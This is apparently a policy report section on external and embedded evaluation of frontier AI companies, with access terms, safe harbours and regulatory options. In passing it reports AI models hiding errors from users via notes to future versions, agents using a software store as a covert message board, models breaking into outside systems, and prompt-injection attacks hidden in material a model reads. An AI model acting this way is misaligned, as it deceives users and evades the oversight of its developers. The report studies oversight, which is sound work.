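The case for white-box access is stronger for some kinds of access than for others. In the auditing games, tools for reading a model's internals often helped little, but auditors who were allowed to train the model restored its hidden abilities. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see information outside the model, such as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. An account gives a researcher none of these. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that testing through external interfaces gives little insight into a company's internal practices.

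Two years later, outside evaluators were still short of access, information and time, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for signs of scheming, warned that without deeper access, outsiders may soon be unable to verify claims about loss of control. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more access, but their complaint is consistent with developers' own system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appeared repeatedly, and developers funded some of them.

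The main argument against deeper access is again security. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts on the risks and matched them to the types of access that create them. A developer can avoid the worst risks by letting testers run experiments on its own machines, but the testers then depend on the developer again.

### Permission to test

Even ordinary accounts come with terms of service that commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do. In September 2024 OpenAI emailed people who had tried to make its o1 model reveal its hidden reasoning, warning that they could lose access. Marco Figueroa, who managed Mozilla's programme for rewarding people who find flaws in AI systems, received one of these emails and complained that it hindered his safety research.

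Companies do carry out such threats, at least against rivals. Mezha's *OpenAI та Anthropic провели взаємну оцінку безпеки своїх моделей ШІ* reports that in August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools over a possible breach of Anthropic's terms. That same month, the two companies published safety tests of each other's models. Anthropic found worrying behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so rivals can be useful outside checkers when both agree.

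Researchers also risk being sued or, in theory, prosecuted under American computer-crime law. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but companies can still sue. It's unclear whether the policy covers someone who studies a model's dangerous advice or bias, since neither is an ordinary security flaw. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt AI safety research from the copyright rule against breaking digital locks. The Copyright Office had concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their platforms, not from that rule.

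Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two remedies in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*:

- **A legal safe harbour**, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws.
- **A technical safe harbour**, in which it promises not to close their accounts for such research.

An attacker can pose as a researcher, and a request for a pathogen's genome looks the same from either. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other independent bodies vet researchers in advance, and that companies offer a fair appeal to anyone they ban. It would be simpler for companies to do the vetting, but they could then favour researchers who are friendly to them.

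*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and other colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of more than security bugs, and a shared centre to pass reports on. A trick that breaks one company's model often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one company leaves the rest exposed.

OpenAI extended its promise not to sue to academic model safety research after seeing a draft of the 2024 safe harbour proposal, though the promise's exact scope was unclear. Bommasani and colleagues recommended safe harbours to California, but the legislature left them out of SB 53.

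Signatories to the EU's code of practice promise to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models with systemic risk. This includes the most capable versions on the market and, with some exceptions, the versions with the fewest safeguards. Signatories also promise not to retaliate legally or technically against evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings. Evaluators have to follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

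This is a real safe harbour, but the companies write the criteria for choosing evaluators, and a researcher they reject may get neither access nor protection. Elsewhere, companies still grant the best access at their own discretion. OpenAI, for example, describes its outside testing programme as "inviting external experts to test our frontier models".

### Do companies act on what outsiders find?

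In November 2026 Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler published the first large count of how companies respond to outside findings, the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed these down:

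1. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.
2. Of these, 211 were adverse. To count, a finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that could be a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.
3. Of the adverse findings, 179 met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set beforehand.
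4. For 154 of those 179, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented.

A company's response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the mitigation publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. A general statement that the company takes safety seriously would not count, nor would a new filter that it announced without mentioning the report that prompted it.

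Companies may have acted without documenting it, so the 86% doesn't measure how often they ignored a problem. A developer may have fixed a flaw the same week and said nothing, perhaps because describing it would help attackers. It may have replaced the model before the report came out, or answered the evaluator privately. Requiring explicit attribution probably excludes many real fixes, since companies have little reason to credit their critics. The true share of ignored findings could therefore be much lower. Casper has argued for deeper outside access since 2024, so it would be useful for someone with no stake in that argument to repeat the coding.

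The figure is still useful to a regulator, who can't rely on repairs that nobody can see. Governments did little with the findings either. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case. In the Volkswagen affair, by contrast, officials followed up the university's report for over a year.

A documented response can also be worthless, as Volkswagen's recall was. OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, but UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so outsiders had to rely on OpenAI's claim that the fix worked.

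*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a procedure that would address both problems. A company would document what it did about each finding and why, and send that record to the evaluator and a public oversight body. The evaluator would then retest the model and check that the fix had not broken anything else.

Such a procedure can work even if the evaluator has no power to punish. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. But the transportation secretary must respond in writing within 90 days to any addressed to the department, and the board publicly records whether it finds the responses acceptable. A legislature could place a similar duty to respond on AI developers without first deciding how safe a model must be.

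### What open-weight models can teach

Researchers can study an open-weight model without anyone's permission, and the developer can't alter their downloaded copy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six model evaluations between April 2025 and September 2026, five of which were partnerships with developers. The sixth, which METR marks "No company involvement", covered DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of open-weight models.

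Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail the closed frontier by about four months. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, the best closed models can handle tasks about twice as long as the best open ones can. Six weeks of internal use before release, as with Claude Mythos Preview, raises the factor to about 2.5. Open models therefore give officials a rough minimum for what closed ones can do. If a developer reports that its newest model can't complete a task that an open model completes, an official should first suspect weak elicitation.

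Open models are also useful for practice and for research on testing methods. A regulator's staff can learn elicitation on them, remove their safeguards, and plant a hidden behaviour to see whether their tests catch it, as *AuditBench* did with Llama. If a testing method fails on an open model when the tester has every advantage, there is little reason to trust it on a closed model that the tester can only reach through an account.

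Findings about behaviour transfer much less well. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers hid instructions in material that the model was reading. Within 15 attacks, they took over Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time, compared with 2.3% for Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan develops some of its benchmarks with Nvidia, so this result reflects badly on a partner. iAfrica reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. But closed models also differed greatly from one another in how often they cheated, so nobody could have predicted Astra's rate by studying Llama.

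Outsiders also can't learn about a closed developer's filters, monitoring or internal use by studying an open model. Open weights usually come without the training data, which helped auditors most when they looked for a model's hidden motivation in Anthropic's game. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, publishes the data and many checkpoints for its OLMo models. Researchers can use these to trace how a behaviour develops during training, but the models are far less capable than the ones regulators worry about.

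## Does placing evaluators inside the company solve the problem?

Outsiders have to get inside the company to see how a developer trains, monitors and uses its own models. Embedded evaluators work for an outside organisation but have desks at the developer and nearly the same access as an employee. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given a team from METR this kind of access, and in November OpenAI announced a more limited programme with four organisations. These evaluators are there at the developer's invitation, and no public authority has to act on what they find.

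### What a finished model can't show

Developers used to call in outside testers mostly after training, shortly before a launch. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports that people in the field think this is too late, because outsiders then can't catch misbehaviour as it develops in training or watch for risky uses inside the company. OpenAI has published an example of misbehaviour that outside testers might catch during training. GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misbehaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

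Training records also help an evaluator interpret a reassuring result. Suppose a model doesn't resist when testers try to shut it down. TecnoAndroid reports that, according to John Steidley of Palisade Research, only someone with the records can tell whether the developer trained the model to do well on that test.

Other risks come from a company's procedures. In June OpenAI's on-call staff let a test continue even though its agents were using a software store as a message board, and no test of the model itself could have revealed that mistake. Many researchers, including some at Apollo Research, believe outside observers working permanently at OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI's own staff saw several warning signs without understanding them. An evaluator would have had to see the same alerts and take them more seriously.

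### What the companies promised in September

On September 12 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow the pace of model advances. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, and that he committed Anthropic to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the same day that his company would follow, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

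On September 29 executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document. NPR reported that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing their safety practices. This asks for less than Altman had promised. A company could arguably satisfy the accord by having a consultant spend a week reading its safety policies. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted in October that nobody had settled who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would have or whom they would report to.

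### Anthropic and METR

METR's team at Anthropic has six people. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

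Evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Not seeing the architecture could matter to METR, for example if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work with other companies. It said in its announcement that it generally tries to share architectural details, after an internal review, when an assessment requires them.

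Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories the two sides defined beforehand, and METR can then say publicly whether it thinks each removal was justified. These terms are much better than those for METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, when the company could have blocked a whole review. Anthropic seems to have softened its position during the talks. Reuters had reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over publication, but a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

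METR's arrangement is the highest of three tiers:

1. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the company's August risk report, is in this tier.
2. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute.
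3. The highest tier adds employee-like access. In October METR was the only organisation in it.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic.

Apollo will study whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them, or their successors, under human control. Transluce will review the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful actions. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, that METR had proposed a broader survey. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse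 models' internals during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

The table compares the three arrangements with the fullest published terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and duration | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff |
| Scope | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about subversion | OpenAI's tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
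| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, with three excluded categories | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Conversations with staff | As with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers who can provide context |
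| What the developer can remove from a report | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Confidential information, including evidence for the conclusions | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about its limits | Whether the redactions were justified | How redactions affect the conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions |

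OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring in OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. So they can't see what employees tell one another there about a problem. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

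Apollo also can't publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from having gossip or misunderstandings published. But suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that her team dropped a test because the results looked bad. If no record of the decision exists, OpenAI can keep her account out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions.

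Transluce can examine at least one model that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it is not allowed to publish results about such models. Those are the results a regulator is least likely to get any other way. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Anthropic has come close to keeping Amodei's promise, at least with one evaluator, but OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's. Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly meets those commitments, but that OpenAI's failure to mention Altman's pledge looks like a retreat from it. These are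 first pilots, so OpenAI may still widen them.

### How Apollo checks a developer's claims

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the questions for its assessment. OpenAI turns them into four claims for Apollo to test:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their controls.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
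3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. If a model reasoned about subversion, OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning.

An evaluator that works this way starts with a claim by the developer and asks for any evidence that could disprove it. Apollo thinks a fully independent check requires the same access as an employee, including any data, logs and documents that the developer would prefer to hide. In the pilot it gets less, because OpenAI can withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The evaluator then publishes its conclusion without revealing the confidential information behind it, and describes what it could not examine. Apollo calls its right to describe these limits "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential.

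Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than an outsider can. It argues that detecting a scheming model takes different skills from building models, and that an evaluator can develop those skills by working with several companies. Developing them this way depends on outside review becoming normal practice, since an evaluator with only one cooperative client has no other company to compare it with.

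The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose models have made three separate attempts at subversion inside OpenAI, and monitoring has a 50% chance of catching each one. It would still miss all three 12.5% of the time. If monitoring catches only one attempt in ten, it would miss all three 73% of the time. Apollo's assessment of whether OpenAI can detect subversive reasoning may therefore be more useful to an official than a finding that nobody has seen any.

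One drawback of testing stated claims is that a company can choose them. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four OpenAI assessments covers whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo could confirm every claim on its list without learning how OpenAI's on-call staff now handle an alert like the one in June. METR's agreement with Anthropic does include company practices.

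### Three dismissals

Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. At least two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

The researchers believe that OpenAI punished them for working with outsiders or speaking up about safety. Korbak wrote that the company told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He suspected the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations.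 He denied sharing any intellectual property. The three said in a letter that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI gave a different account on October 9. It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. It also promised to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes and to go ahead with outside assessors. The full statement is in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*.

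Nobody outside the company can tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not published its findings and Korbak says he received nothing in writing. Both could be partly true, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to help an investigation. But the dismissals can discourage conversation whichever account is right. Balesni said on X that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried the company would search their phones.

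This is a serious loss for an embedded evaluator, who often learns from a casual remark which document to request. OpenAI's list of approved employees might help a little, because people on it at least know that they may talk, but everyone else has a reason to stay quiet. Anthropic's rule instead lets employees talk unless the subject falls into an excluded category. California's whistleblower law offers limited help because it does not clearly protect disclosures to an embedded evaluator.

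### Are they like bank examiners?

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider does, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect.

The biggest difference is that bank examiners are public officials. In the United States a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, and deliberately obstructing an examination is a crime. If examiners find unsafe practices, their agency can order the bank to stop them. METR has a contract with Anthropic, and its main sanction is an unfavourable report. It is freer than bank examiners to publish what it finds, because American regulators keep most examination findings confidential.

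Banks also get larger teams of examiners, who rotate and can draw on decades of earlier examinations. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs makes this point in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* and argues that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He expects them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with internal documents.

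A rough calculation supports him. If six evaluators each read 50 transcripts a day for 80 working days, they would get through 24,000. Even if those were a random sample and all harmless, the evaluators could be 95% confident only that misbehaviour occurs in fewer than about 1 run in 8,000. At that rate, every billion runs would include 125,000 bad ones, and OpenAI searched billions of runs after the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators don't have to read at random, though. Automated readers can pick out suspicious transcripts, and a skilled person can find a problem in two hours, as Anthropic's sabotage trial showed. A small team can therefore discover serious problems, but it can't give much assurance that there are no others.

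Resident examiners can also absorb the outlook of the people they examine. In 2009 David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, reviewed the New York Federal Reserve's supervision of banks and found that its examiners deferred too much to the banks, despite having public salaries and legal powers. METR's team will share an office with Anthropic's staff. Under the agreement, the team's METR colleagues cannot see Anthropic's material, even if they work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects the company's secrets, but it also leaves fewer people who might notice the team becoming too sympathetic. Rotating the evaluators would help, but it would mean replacing them just as they learn how the company works.

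### Consent and money

All of these evaluators depend on the developer's continued consent. Transluce can ask for more access during its pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the foundation's safety committee, so no one outside the OpenAI organisation decides the dispute. The two sides also plan a longer assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details, so Transluce may well be negotiating access for it while writing up its first findings.

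The companies have a fair reason to keep some control, since evaluators can have security problems too. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator with documents from several developers would be a much more tempting target.

Money is another source of dependence. Anthropic requires evaluators to be independent, meaning that they hold no stake in the company and don't rely on it financially or operationally. Yet it named Accenture, a consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. It's hard to see how Accenture meets Anthropic's own requirement,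 though it could still produce an honest assessment. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, and the case of Gujarat's factory auditors supports their argument.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, because its findings mainly serve OpenAI's researchers. He also mentions a report that Goodfire turned down an offer from OpenAI to buy it for over $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence. Helping to debug a training run may make models safer, but an official shouldn't count it as outside scrutiny.

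Evaluators can avoid taking developers' money if someone else pays. Transluce accepts no fee for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. METR raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, about seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing centre. But donors can lose interest, and most evaluators can't raise that much.

### The first reports

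METR's account of its visits to OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack and its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports come closest to published embedded assessments. The reviews show how much an evaluator can learn without working inside the company. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, a draft of the company's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to indicate where this private evidence influenced its conclusions.

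SecureBio has published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and METR is investigating incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. In November Boise State Public Radio mentioned a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development, which had alarmed some people in the field. The OpenAI pilots will take longer. Transluce's six-week pilot runs until about mid-January 2027, and Apollo plans two reports, one on training and another on tests, internal use and detection.

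### Who has to act on a report?

If Apollo reported in 2027 that OpenAI's monitoring would miss much subversive reasoning, OpenAI could fix the problem, dispute the finding or do nothing. Neither Apollo nor the White House accord could force it to act. For most of the significant outside findings, the Belfer Center's researchers could find no specific public response from developers.

A regulator would still benefit from comparing the developer's account with that of someone who had seen the evidence. Officials would also know what to ask about if they saw a note that OpenAI had removed a passage or declined to confirm a conversation. The EU AI Office could then demand the relevant documents, and California's attorney general could seek them in court. In the same week that OpenAI announced its assessors, he sued the company over what he describes as 80 incidents of "loss of control".

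Officials without such powers would see only the public version, with its gaps. They might ask the evaluators to fill those gaps, but confidentiality agreements could prevent the evaluators from answering. Under Transluce's terms, the complete findings go to a committee of the foundation behind the company, but not to any government body. Sending a regulator the same copy on the same day would have few drawbacks, provided the regulator could keep it secure.

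## Can a regulator act well while knowing less than the company?

An embedded evaluator's report helps only an official who can understand it. Legislators can reduce how much the official has to understand by requiring someone better informed to prove that a model is safe, pay for the damage it does, or vouch for it. Each of these rules still requires the official to know something, and most of them work worst for rare catastrophes.

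Suppose a developer wants its staff to use a newly trained model to write training code for the next one. The developer tells the regulator that this is safe, and the regulator has no way to test the model.

### Making the developer prove safety

The law could prohibit the use of a model until its developer submits a safety case and an official accepts it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people.

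The rule makes doubt expensive for the developer. If the evidence is thin, its staff can't use the model, so it gains nothing by keeping quiet or stopping its tests early. The official no longer has to find the danger herself, but she does have to judge the argument. Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe several arguments a developer could make, including these:

- The model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
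- The company's controls would stop it if it tried.
- It would not try.

The argument that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities gets weaker with every generation, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.6. An argument based on controls depends on the people who answer the alerts as well as the monitoring software. An argument based on good behaviour depends on tests that the model may recognise as tests. An official who doesn't know about these weaknesses won't look for them.

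A bad safety case can get past experts too. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems, which drew up the case, had left 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, had signed off the work without reading the reports it was supposed to check.

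Suppose a quarter of developers' safety cases contain a serious flaw, and the regulator accepts every sound case. If it spots only one flawed case in five, 21% of the cases it accepts will still be flawed, so its approval adds almost no assurance. If it spots four in five, the share falls to about 6%. Requiring safety cases therefore does little for a regulator that can't judge them, beyond making developers write down their reasoning.

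### Checking how the company manages risk

*Management-Based Regulation* (Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, 2003) compares rules that prescribe a method, rules that prescribe a result, and rules that make a company plan how to control its own risks. Officials must know what works to prescribe a method, and they must be able to measure a result to prescribe it. Coglianese and Lazer argue that planning rules are most useful when companies differ too much for a single method and the government can't easily measure results. Frontier AI fits both conditions, and California's SB 53 is largely a planning rule.

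Some evidence suggests that such rules work. In the 1990s several American states made factories write plans for reducing their use or release of toxic chemicals. Massachusetts, for example, required a plan but did not require the factory to carry it out. Lori Bennear (2007) compared factories in states with and without these laws and found that toxic releases fell by roughly 30% more where factories had to plan. The effect faded after about six years, possibly because factories found the cheap improvements first, many of which saved them money. An AI developer has less to gain from discovering that it should delay a model.

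In the example, the developer could start using the model after completing its own review. The official would need to know what a good review looks like, but not whether this model is safe. She could check that the right people signed off and that someone had the authority to say no. But a company can follow a sensible process and still miss the danger, as Anthropic did in its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview.

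### Making the developer pay

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes, however careful it was. The regulator doesn't have to judge the model beforehand. The developer in the example could start using the model immediately, but would have to weigh the possible damage against the benefit. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell argued that liability has the advantage when companies know more about their risks than the government does. If a company couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit, regulation has the advantage.

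Under negligence liability, a company pays damages only if it took too little care, so a court has to decide how much care was reasonable. Because there are only a few frontier developers, the obvious benchmark is what the others do. Strict liability avoids that question, though a court must still establish what caused the harm.

Shavell's exceptions matter a great deal here. Suppose the model has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and the company could pay at most $50 billion. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $500 million. It would therefore refuse to spend $1 billion on a precaution that eliminated the risk, even though the precaution would prevent $5 billion in expected damage.

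Victims also have to know whom to sue, and Australia learned of the Medicare breach only because OpenAI searched its old logs. If liability were the only rule, a company that searched its logs would be collecting evidence against itself. Companies therefore also need a legal duty to tell victims about the harm they find, and probably a duty to search for it.

Gabriel Weil (2024) has proposed that courts award extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe that no company could pay for. This would make developers face more of the risk while they can still pay. However, a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, which takes the kind of expertise that liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

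### Making the developer buy insurance

Compulsory insurance adds another party with money at stake. Koivula and Tlaie recall that after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV organisations, which now inspect products ranging from cars to medical devices. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for mandatory liability insurance in AI because an insurer that misjudges a developer loses its own capital.

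The regulator would have to decide how much cover to require and then check that the developer has bought it. The premium would also give the regulator an estimate of the risk that it can understand. Suppose an insurer charges $25 million a year for $1 billion of cover, having added a quarter to its expected losses for costs and profit. It then expects to pay out $20 million a year, which corresponds to a 2% annual chance of a full claim. If the developer has called the risk negligible, an official can ask why its insurer disagrees.

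But the insurer's knowledge of the model starts with the developer's answers to its questions. Boiler insurers could correct their mistakes because boilers exploded fairly often and one at a time. Nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and one flaw could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. Koivula and Tlaie see the global nature of the risks as a serious obstacle. They add that insurance needs strong liability laws, since a company that nobody can sue has little to insure.

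The insurer also has no financial stake in losses above the policy limit. With $1 billion of cover, it loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $500 billion one, so a regulator can't learn from its price how likely the larger accident is. American law requires nuclear operators to provide about $16 billion of cover between them and caps their liability at that amount. Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage beyond it.

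Insurers don't always act as inspectors either. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz (2022) argue that insurers often do little to make their customers safer. Insurers can usually raise premiums or exclude a risk more easily than they can understand it.

### Licensing private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, has long argued for "regulatory markets". She and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in 2019. It works roughly like this:

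1. The government decides what outcomes it wants, such as a maximum acceptable risk.
2. It licenses private organisations that can show they are able to achieve those outcomes.
3. Every developer must buy oversight from one of them.
4. The private regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any that fail.

The government doesn't need to know how to test a model, but it needs to know whether private regulators achieve the outcomes it sets. If it can't tell, the easiest way for them to win customers is to be lenient. Credit rating agencies show how badly this can go. Banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and financial regulators relied on the ratings. The US inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. That failure became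 visible within a few years because borrowers stopped paying, but a private regulator that is careless about a rare catastrophe might never be found out.

California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, adopt only part of Hadfield's idea. Governor Newsom signed both on September 9, 2026. SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that an executive order issued nine days after the signing moved some deadlines forward by about a year, so the agency must publish its criteria for verifiers by May 2027.

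Developers don't have to hire a verifier, but the law gives them a mild incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The 2025 version went much further, since it would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That might have persuaded more companies to take part, but it would also have let verifiers weaken the liability of the developers who hired them.

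Amendments made on August 24 also removed a proposed safety commission and minimum safety standards, according to a letter from the software industry's trade association, which welcomed the changes (BSA, 2026). Without state standards, the first step of Hadfield's scheme is missing. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency has to decide whether these are any good.

BSA still opposed the bill, partly because it sets no minimum experience for verifiers and no criteria for judging whether their methods are sound. The association, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, would rather rely on companies' own risk management and impact assessments, which would leave the state knowing less. But its criticism is fair, because an agency that can't evaluate a model may also struggle to judge whether a verifier can.

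Both laws try to keep auditors honest. AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company they are auditing, or taking on an audit if they have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 forbids fees that depend on the result, but verifiers may still take market-rate payment from the company they assess, as Gujarat's factory auditors did. AI Frontiers considers this payment arrangement the main flaw in such schemes. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the developers.

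The state might not learn much even from an honest verifier. SB 813 requires an annual report on the verifier's methods, funding and governance, but not on what the verifier found at any company. AB 1405 has the auditor give its report to the company it audited. Illinois at least lets officials request the audit reports it requires.

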